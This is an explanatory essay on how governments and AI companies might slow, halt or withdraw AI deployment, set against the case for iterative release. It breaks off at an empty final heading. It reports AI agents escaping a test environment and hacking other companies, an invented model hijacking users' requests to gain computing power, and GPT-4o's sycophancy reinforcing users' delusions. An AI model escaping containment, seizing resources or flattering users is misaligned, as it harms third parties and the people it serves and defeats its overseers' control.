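# Slowing or Halting AI Deployment by Regulation, and the Case for Releasing AI Quickly

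## What does it mean to slow or halt the deployment of an AI system?

Deploying an AI system means making it available for real use, whether by the public, selected customers or staff inside the company that built it. Slowing deployment means delaying or limiting that use, while halting it means ending the use or preventing it from starting. A developer can do either voluntarily, or a government can require it through a halt order, which is an official order to restrict, suspend or withdraw a system. The debate is mostly about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models (such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants) that are among the most capable of their time.

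### From training to general release

A frontier model begins with pretraining. The developer runs an enormous amount of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips and adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine its output. Shorter rounds of training, called post-training, then turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Outsiders have few ways to control training except through the chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats computing hardware as the main place where a government could intervene, partly because only a few dozen advanced factories make it.

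Developers test a model during training by saving snapshots and measuring what each can do, sometimes using a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Outside groups, including government bodies, may test it too. They can report their findings, but the developer decides how to respond unless a law provides otherwise. Many developers have committed to some limits on that decision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting deployment plans as one of the elements they share.

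For example, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, records that early signs in training pointed to a large jump in ability. Anthropic therefore held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model that it has not released, began on 24 February 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes Anthropic's admission that the most concerning behaviour appeared only after the review, in monitored internal use.

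Hardly anyone outside a company can intervene while it is using an AI system only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal use produces none of the user reports, press coverage or independent research through which regulators learn about a released system.

In testing, Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. In April, Anthropic released it only to a few organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive security work. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, counts it as the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld from the public entirely. This was a cautious form of staged release, in which a developer releases a model to a small group first, then to wider groups if no serious problem appears.

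Anthropic made comparable abilities generally available on 9 June, when it launched one new model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had extra safeguards. Anthropic gave vetted partners Claude Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted. The company kept the same split for the next versions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

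Legal controls on deployment most often apply at release. Some states require pre-release approval, meaning that an authority or an accredited tester must clear a system before it is released. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) explains that in China, providers of generative models that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must first register them and pass a security assessment. After release, the developer can still restrict the model, as can a cloud company that runs it on the developer's behalf. A government with the legal power can order either of them to restrict it.

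### Hosted and open-weight models

All of this intervention after release assumes that somebody still controls the model, and that depends on where the weights are.

A hosted model runs on servers that its provider owns or rents. A user types a question into a website, or a customer's software sends one through a programming interface, and the servers compute the reply. Because every request goes through these servers and users never have a copy of the model, the provider can switch it off by refusing requests, and can restore access later. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 some time after the June launch and later restored both.

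Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. The developer can't refuse requests to these copies because it never receives them. It can take down the original file and stop supporting the model, but the copies keep working. Built-in safeguards don't last long either, because anyone with the weights can train the model further. Removing a model's safety training can cost as little as $200, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*.

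A hosted model can also become nearly open-weight if someone steals or leaks its weights. Meta's LLaMA spread beyond its intended users through a leak.

Regulation can still limit some uses of open-weight models. Running a large model for many users takes a lot of computing power, and most of that is in data centres owned by a few cloud companies, which could find a harmful service and shut it down. They could not shut down a copy running on private hardware. This limitation matters more when the downloadable models are more capable, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put them less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

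### The range of measures

Later proposals build on the list of measures in *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023). The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a 2026 bill in the US Congress, even borrows the name "deployment corrections". The paper's premise is that testing before release will miss some dangers. Some appear only when a model is exposed to hostile users or other software. Others arise after release, when users find ways to make the model more capable, for example by running it in a loop as an agent that sets its own next task.

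"Deployment Corrections" borrows from the way security teams handle computer break-ins and sorts the possible responses into five groups: restrictions on users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its capabilities, restrictions on what it may be used for, and shutdown. It treats a return to an earlier model as a fallback for customers. The paper covers only models already in use, but refusing to release a model belongs on the same scale. The groups are meant to be combined, and any ranking from mild to severe is rough, since banning one account affects fewer people than limiting everyone's use.

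Suppose a company hosts a model for many business customers, and its security staff discover that some users are getting the model to find flaws in hospital networks and write code to exploit them.

The mildest general response is to throttle use by capping the number of prompts a customer can send each hour. This would hinder an attacker who needs many prompts to probe thousands of machines, but most office workers would never reach the cap. O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a company brings back an hourly limit for everyone except vetted, safety-critical customers such as emergency services, and lifts it after spending several months tracking down the culprits. However, throttling does not remove the model's ability to help attackers, and a single good exploit may not take many prompts.

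The company could instead disable one capability. It might filter out replies that look like malware, cut the model's connection to other programs, or retrain it to refuse attack work. In Fable 5, for example, separate AI systems screen each request, and requests that touch on cybersecurity go to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. By Anthropic's early figures, the safeguards on all topics together trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic concedes that some of the requests they catch are harmless. In the hospital example, such safeguards would also hinder the hospital's own security team, which asks much the same questions as the attacker.

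Restricting users avoids this problem. The company can block the offending accounts, but the attackers can return under new names unless it checks who its customers are. A stricter option is an allowlist, which gives only people the company has vetted access to the model, or to the dangerous part of it. Mythos 5 is released this way.

Returning to an earlier version replaces the new model with its predecessor for all users. This helps only if the predecessor lacks the dangerous ability. Developers may not know at first whether it does, so O'Brien and colleagues allow for withdrawing several versions at once. The change may also break customers' products, for instance if the older model cannot process documents as long as the newer one could.

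In a suspension, the company switches off all access while it looks for a remedy. Another invented case in *Deployment corrections* resembles the hospital example. Attackers break through a model's filters faster than its developer can repair them. The developer considers keeping the service on for vetted customers but decides that the attackers could hijack those accounts, so it shuts everyone out until it has retrained and tested its defences.

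Withdrawal removes the model from the market with no plan to bring it back. The company may go further by destroying the weights or accepting a ban on relaunch until independent reviewers approve.

Refusing to release a model is the most complete measure, because the public never gets it. In the example, the company or an authority would find the same ability in the successor during testing and keep that model off the market. Refusal is also the least disruptive measure in one respect, because no customer depends on the model yet.

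Suspending or withdrawing an AI system is hard once others depend on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a language model, after three days, before anyone had built much on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more once a model is built into many other products. A shutdown then breaks those products, sends customers to less careful competitors, and could cause deaths in some industries.

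Their answer is mostly preparation. The developer writes the right to restrict the model into its contracts, arranges backup systems with safety-critical customers, and decides in advance which events trigger which response and who may order it. In their third invented case, a model hijacks other users' requests at night to gain computing power, and the head of the security team shuts it down under a standing plan while the chief executive is asleep. If the triggers are too sensitive, staff learn to ignore the alarms or the company withdraws a sound model unnecessarily; if they are too lax, the company may miss a catastrophe. A shutdown can also come too late to undo some harm. Once the attack code from the hospital example is circulating, switching off the model will not remove it from circulation, though it may prevent the next attack.

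### Pausing training, barring release, ordering withdrawal

People often use "pause" or "halt" for three different things.

A pause on training stops developers from making new models above some level of capability. The best-known call for one, the 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked for six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a debate among people who all thought AI dangerous, describes how such a ban would usually forbid new models that take more computing power to train than, say, GPT-4, but still allow smaller ones, perhaps under a regulator. Enforcement would work through hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking chips and building tamper-proof limits into them, and distinguishes this approach from oversight after deployment. Thresholds in such proposals count arithmetic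 operations, and one common figure is 10<sup>25</sup> over a whole training run.

A ban on release applies to a model that already exists. The developer cannot offer the model to customers, but its staff can keep using it unless the rule also covers internal deployment. The weights also remain on the developer's servers, where someone could steal them.

An order to withdraw a model applies to one that people already use. The order has to name somebody who can carry it out, so it works for hosted models but largely fails for open-weight ones.

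In the hospital example, a training pause a year earlier might have prevented the model from existing, but the same pause today would leave it running. This is why Barnett and colleagues separate the power to restrict training from the power to restrict inference, the running of a finished model. A bar on release would also come too late for this model and would apply only to its successor. An order to withdraw would apply to this model, but it would not stop the company from training the successor.

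### The two positions

One side holds that governments should build the legal and technical ability to slow, restrict or withdraw AI systems before they need it. Barnett and colleagues argue this for halting both development and deployment. They want the necessary technology and chip tracking in place early because they expect a halt to be difficult without them, even if governments want one.

The other side favours iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models early and often to learn from their use and let society adapt. Its supporters hold that use reveals faults, and that people can correct them more safely when progress is gradual than after a sudden jump in capability.

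## Why build the power to halt AI before there is a reason to use it?

Someone can want governments to prepare for a halt without believing that any AI system is dangerous enough to halt today. The case depends on only four claims: that institutions take years to build, that evidence of danger may come late and suddenly, that some harms cannot be undone, and that any company that stopped alone would lose too much to its competitors.

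### Why waiting might be too late

A government that wants to restrict an AI model needs staff who understand it, secure ways to test it, and laws that settle who may order what. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expect these to take years to put in place. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), the fullest statement of the argument, they point out that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, and that both the US and the EU struggle to fill AI posts because companies pay much more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also complains in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that political institutions move slowly, comparing them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

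The evidence may also come late. Anthropic saw the most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview only after its staff had begun using the model. People also tend to misjudge exponential growth, which looks unimportant for a long time. Winter and Bullock recall that for more than a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power would level off, while the industry grew by about 25% a year. AI progress might speed up further through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

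Suppose an agency and its legal powers take three years to build, and clear warning comes six months before serious harm. A government that starts building at the warning will be ready two and a half years after the harm begins. If the warning comes four years ahead, the government can safely wait for it. Much of the disagreement with supporters of quick release is about how early the warning will come.

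A late halt matters less when people can repair the damage. A company can patch a chatbot that insults its users, but it cannot recall stolen weights or attack code that is already circulating. The argument also depends on competition keeping developers from stopping on their own when they see danger. If they could simply stop, governments would have less need for the power to make them.

### Radical optionality

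Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid overregulation for now while rapidly building the capacity to regulate well later. The aim is to preserve option value, the benefit of keeping choices open until more is known. They call the approach "radical" because it would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on this.

The essay starts from four assumptions. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, might arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. A technology with its military uses will need some government oversight. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years. A preview version of the essay by Winter and Bullock also assumes that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks. The argument works without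 this assumption, since a pessimist has at least as much reason to want a competent government.

They reject the view that governments should leave AI to the market, though they have some sympathy for it. They think overregulation of nuclear power caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people went on breathing pollution from other fuels. But hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons. They think people who want no AI regulation at all tacitly assume that AI will never become as powerful as those weapons. If it does, governments will step in anyway, and an unprepared government is likely to regulate badly.

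Winter and Bullock also reject the precautionary principle, which in its strictest form forbids an activity until its developer proves it safe. That form ignores the harm that regulation can do. Some scholars reply that even a small chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that research would continue in authoritarian states. They accept that milder versions of the principle, which weigh the drawbacks of regulating against those of not regulating, may fit with their own approach.

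A third alternative is to predict the risks and write the rules in advance. They object that attempts to do this have a poor record. For example, Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. Once a government has chosen a scheme, changing it is slow and expensive.

Most of the proposed measures are about information. Companies would report sensitive facts about their models to a government office and publish the rest, and auditors would check whether they followed their own safety plans. Staff who warned the government of a serious danger would have legal protection even if their employer had broken no law. Government bodies would test models themselves and share results with close allies, and companies would get clear permission under antitrust law to exchange certain safety information.

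Governments would also pay AI specialists more and could keep a reserve of private-sector experts for emergencies. They would write detailed security standards for AI companies, because a government cannot control how a foreign power uses a model it has stolen.

The remaining measures keep the law adaptable. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition, since a fixed one can quickly become outdated. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. Winter and Bullock also favour rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, and they oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws before Congress has a replacement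 for those laws.

### Why a company may not stop alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position with a standard example from game theory. In a two-company version, A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers below are invented. Higher is better, and A's result comes first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
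| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed.

A promise to slow down doesn't change these numbers, so each company still gains by breaking it. But suppose a law takes 2 points from any company that races. Racing then earns a company 2 if the other slows and −1 if the other also races, while slowing earns 3 or 0, so both slow.

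The companies might also be playing a different game. Suppose each thinks that racing ahead alone could end in a disaster that ruins it too, so that the payoff is 2 instead of 4. Then a company does best by slowing if the other slows, and by racing if the other races. Inspection might be enough, because each company only needs to know what the other is doing. Real companies are more numerous and choose repeatedly, but which game they are playing still affects whether they need a law with penalties or only an inspector they all trust.

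*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out an early scheme for AI developers to pause together. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. They then investigate, add safeguards, and resume only when they meet set safety thresholds. The pause covers both training and deployment, including similar models already in use, so participants would have to keep the weights of their frontier models private.

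Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to hold a developer to the pause: public pressure, an agreement among the developers, a shared auditor who tests everyone's models, and a law. Public pressure is the easiest to arrange, but it does the least to change developers' incentives. A shared auditor would suit companies that mainly lack assurance about one another.

In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Alaga and Schuett leave open what "sufficiently" means, and how similar two models must be for a failure in one to stop the other. They also note that competitors who agree to pause may violate antitrust law, which forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition.

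### From an essay to an open letter

Winter and Bullock's essay appeared in April 2026. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark shared the idea in issue 456 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. In June, Anthropic published research on recursive self-improvement that it said "points to the need for tools to deliberately pace the frontier". On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

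thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives the text in full. The letter has one request: that the US government back international work on technical and governance tools with which to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers write that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

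The letter does not call for a slowdown now, and it does not specify the tools, the conditions for using them, or who would decide. It concerns the development of more capable models, so a government could grant the request and still have no power to withdraw a model from the public.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026). By 2 August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI. Anthropic's staff supplied nearly half of the early names. According to a rough count that thezvi quotes, which uses LinkedIn for workforce sizes, 9.8% of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Hardly anyone from Elon Musk's AI company had signed. OpenAI and Anthropic both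 endorsed the letter as companies.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the letter far too soft. Its phrase "emerging risks", for instance, could mean today's security breaches or the end of humanity. thezvi agrees that the wording is ambiguous but thinks this was the right choice because it let people with very different fears sign. The letter is therefore good evidence that many people in the industry want the option to slow down, but weak evidence about when they would want to use it.

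### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve AI. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was that the Hugging Face incident had persuaded him that a more capable group of agents that strayed as far from its developers' intentions could do catastrophic damage.

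Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He likens studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are worth studying, in his view, and an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He adds that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

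His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the sort of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
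3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

The evaluators are there to let outsiders verify the rest, which addresses the problem of assurance between companies. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that for the second step, Amodei also asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss joint limits.

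Amodei's main rivals agreed within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to admit independent evaluators too. The next day he added that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption or a law to begin, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", with details still to settle, and connected it to DeepMind's call for an industry standards body, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*.

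David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told the companies to "go ahead", since they set the pace themselves and needed nobody's permission. President Trump rejected the idea altogether, saying that the US was ahead of China and should stay there, and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*). *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that on 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that a slowdown would threaten the American lead less than many people think, so his fear about China may be exaggerated.

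Most of this argument was about how fast companies develop AI. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues for controlling release instead, letting laboratories develop AI at full speed but requiring thorough testing before a model reaches the public, as with new medicines. This would not address most of the danger Amodei describes, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

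### Is preparation really cheap?

Winter and Bullock think their measures would cost companies almost nothing. They estimate that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have had about five companies each email the government every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the rule but did not object to the basic idea. Audits would be more of a burden, though Winter and Bullock consider it fairly small. Taxpayers would pay most of the cost.

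The authors would spend this money and political capital even if a measure had a 95% chance of achieving nothing. In expectation, a 5% chance of success justifies the spending if the benefit would be more than 20 times the cost, which it might be for a technology this important. But the same reasoning would justify almost any expense, so it can't help a government choose between them. It also seems similar to the argument about extinction that they resist in the precautionary principle. They can fairly reply that they are applying it to public money and still oppose rules that would slow innovation. Spending political capital is harder to defend, because a government that uses it on AI has less for everything else.

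The larger difficulty is that nothing on their list gives a government the power to halt an AI model. Reports, tests and expert staff help a government decide whether to stop a model, but someone still needs the legal authority to order it. The essay makes a good case that the preparations have few downsides, but it does not show the same for the power itself, which faces stronger objections.

### Would governments use the power too readily?

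Winter and Bullock concede that a government with a new power may look for occasions to use it, but they think it short-sighted to keep regulators weak on purpose. They would rely on oversight by elected politicians, and they point out that reporting rules and whistleblower protections are hard to abuse on a large scale.

This is a reasonable defence of the measures they propose. They do not extend it to emergency powers, and they deliberately avoid proposing any broad expansion of those. They cite a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think the government was misusing emergency authorities to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. The government had threatened to force changes to a model and to shut the company out of defence supply chains. They admit that one might want a government to take these same actions quickly in a real emergency.

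Winter and Bullock have no complete answer to the risk that officials will abuse the power to halt AI. They suggest a partial remedy, which is to let officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. An agency that can change its rules quickly may also have to skip public consultation, and Winter and Bullock accept that there is a tradeoff between flexibility and democratic legitimacy. Their best reply is that an unprepared government would probably behave worse in a crisis, perhaps by taking over AI development entirely. That is plausible, but a well-prepared government can still be abusive, so the limits on the power to halt AI matter as much as the power itself.

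### Do the companies want rules that suit them?

Many critics thought Amodei was asking the state to protect his business. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls his plan a classic case of raising rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a burden and then asks the government to impose it on competitors, who may find it harder to bear. The article also uses the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists", which refers to profiteers and moral campaigners who support the same law, and says Amodei is both.

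The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* raises concerns about newcomers, who cannot afford the compliance costs that Anthropic can, and about the evaluators. METR, which Amodei names as a possible evaluator, says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

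A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can lead to a race to the bottom, and objects mainly to letting the industry police itself. The charge of self-interest also applies more to some parts of the programme than to others. Winter and Bullock would place the burdens only on the most capable models and have the government hire its own experts, so an established company would gain less than it would from rules enforced by its allies. The government, or someone else with no ties to the companies, can also choose and pay the evaluators, which would address the worry about them fairly directly.

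### Could the companies slow down now?

Sacks's challenge is harder to answer. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints the post in which he argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so nobody is forcing them to hurry. He adds that they could face enormous claims for compensation if one of their products enables a damaging cyberattack, and that customers already dislike models that behave unpredictably. In terms of the table, Sacks thinks the reward for racing is smaller than the companies claim.

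Events partly support him, since companies have slowed down without a law. OpenAI paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in September. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. At the end of November, Amodei wrote that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks (quoted in HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026).

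These delays are short, though, compared with the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a real difference. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reported in September that none of the companies had named a forthcoming model it would delay as part of the initiative. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new frontier models that month. This is roughly what one would expect if a company could wait a few weeks with little harm but could lose its competitive position by waiting a year.

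Slowing down together would solve that problem, but it raises antitrust issues. Sacks tells the two companies to stop pretending that the law is an obstacle, and in the same post advises them "to agree not to build" superintelligence. Antitrust law might forbid competitors from making such an agreement. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection.

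*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, using the companies' public statements to allege an agreement to slow AI. The allegation is unproven, but the lawsuit gives a cautious company a reason not to discuss timing with its rivals.

Altman's approach avoids some of this risk, since each company can admit evaluators and publish its own standards without agreeing on a pace. It still depends on every company choosing to take part. Amodei prefers regulation because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

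## Why might releasing AI quickly be the safer course?

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare because nobody knows what AI will be able to do. Supporters of iterative deployment start from the same uncertainty and conclude that companies should release models early, while their mistakes do little damage, and correct each model's mistakes before building the next.

OpenAI set out this policy in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as AI that is generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wanted developers to have more than one chance to get such a system right. It also favored wide access because it thought more people would contribute ideas and power would be less concentrated. But it warned that the balance between the benefits and harms of release could shift, in which case it would change its plans significantly.

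Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* added a theory of why this should work. OpenAI now sees AI progress as continuous, with each system a little more useful than the last. On this view, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so OpenAI concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". If progress instead came in one great leap, developers could only practice for it by treating today's weak systems with exaggerated caution.

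### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI's example of its old, cautious approach is GPT-2, a language model from February 2019 that could write a few coherent paragraphs before lapsing into nonsense. Fearing misuse, the company withheld the full model and let a few news outlets try a demonstration. It then released a partial version, and the full one months later (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Many academics thought the fears were overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. In its 2025 post, OpenAI says it was cautious because it then believed AI would advance in a sudden leap.

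Miles Brundage, who took part in the decision and later led the company's policy research, rejects this account. He says none of the caution depended on expecting a leap. OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which in his view was already iterative deployment. He worries that if OpenAI remembers GPT-2 as a false alarm, it may demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it delays a future model.

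thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, adds that the critics of 2019 wanted OpenAI to publish the full model at once, which it could not have undone. The version of the disputed passage that thezvi quotes is also blunter than the one on OpenAI's site. It has caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power, where the site has "outsized".

Sam Altman has since conceded part of Brundage's point. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. Brundage's argument seems stronger. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but OpenAI had to check, and it did so through the staged release.

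### Faults that appear only in use

Some of the best early evidence that using a model reveals problems that testing misses comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to selected developers in June 2020. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations, the large-scale spread of misleading political text. OpenAI caught hundreds of people and groups misusing the model, often for purposes it had not expected to be common, such as spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. It had also capped the length of the model's output because earlier propagandists had written long texts by hand, but a pilot study found that such caps had little effect on violations of its rules.

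A laboratory test probably could not have shown this. But OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected, and competent propagandists try to stay hidden. OpenAI also learned this from a slow release. GPT-3 began as a private trial, and the company kept a waiting list until it was more confident that it could catch misuse.

A better-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which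 took about 24 hours, so the rollback was complete about five days after the release began.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had passed the company's usual checks. Automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results.

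Its early explanation was that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, had combined badly. Together, they weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. One of the changes trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made it more agreeable because people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to block a launch if a model behaves badly, even when its metrics look good, to announce small updates as well as large ones, and to let volunteers try some models first.

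OpenAI concluded that tests will not catch everything and that real use helps to find the rest. The episode only partly supports this. Users' ratings had helped to cause the fault, and users' reactions in the small trial had counted in favour of release. Testers inside the company came closest to spotting the problem beforehand. So use reveals a fault only if somebody is looking for the right thing. OpenAI could undo this mistake in about a day only because it hosted GPT-4o itself and still had the earlier version.

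Users were harmed in the course of this discovery. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* draws on Rolling Stone's accounts of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. The problem predated the update, but according to the commentary, the update made it much worse. Nobody had a reliable figure for how often it happened.

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi had objected to this way of learning in 2023, in The Hill's *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*. He pointed out that a drug company cannot sell a medicine with known safety problems and promise to learn from its customers, but must first test it on volunteers who have given informed consent. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public".

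Mizrahi accepts that researchers keep studying drugs after approval, so the disagreement is mostly about what should happen before general release. OpenAI's plan to use volunteers would partly answer the objection, and a company could adopt it for every model without giving up iterative deployment.

### How small are the steps?

OpenAI argued in 2023 that gradual release would also give the public and policymakers time to experience AI, adapt the economy and pass regulation while the stakes were still fairly low. This is plausible, but OpenAI offered no data for it.

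Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. Most of what the company learned from one model still applies to the next if the next is only slightly more capable, but it may not apply after a large jump. Trager doubts that OpenAI can always release models this way, since a new system may differ greatly from anything it has released before.

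thezvi counts GPT-3, GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model among several plausible jumps in the past, and thinks the most important ones are still to come. The greatest danger would be a jump that makes existing safety methods fail just as the model becomes capable enough for the failure to matter. For this reason thezvi thinks iterative deployment works only if a company also uses it to decide when to stop.

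Claude Mythos Preview looks like a large step, at least in computer security. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 security flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model. That was more than ten times the number it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but a tenfold difference within two browser versions doesn't seem gradual.

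Releasing AI in small, frequent steps helps slow institutions less than it seems to. Suppose AI improves by 12 units a year on an invented scale. A company that releases a model every month takes steps of one unit, while a company that releases one every year takes steps of 12. Monthly releases give people earlier notice and more chances to correct mistakes, but a legislature that needs three years to pass a law faces 36 units of change either way. To give it more time, AI would have to improve more slowly. OpenAI accepted a similar point in 2023, when it wrote that slower progress would be easier to make safe and that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

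### Would a pause weaken feedback?

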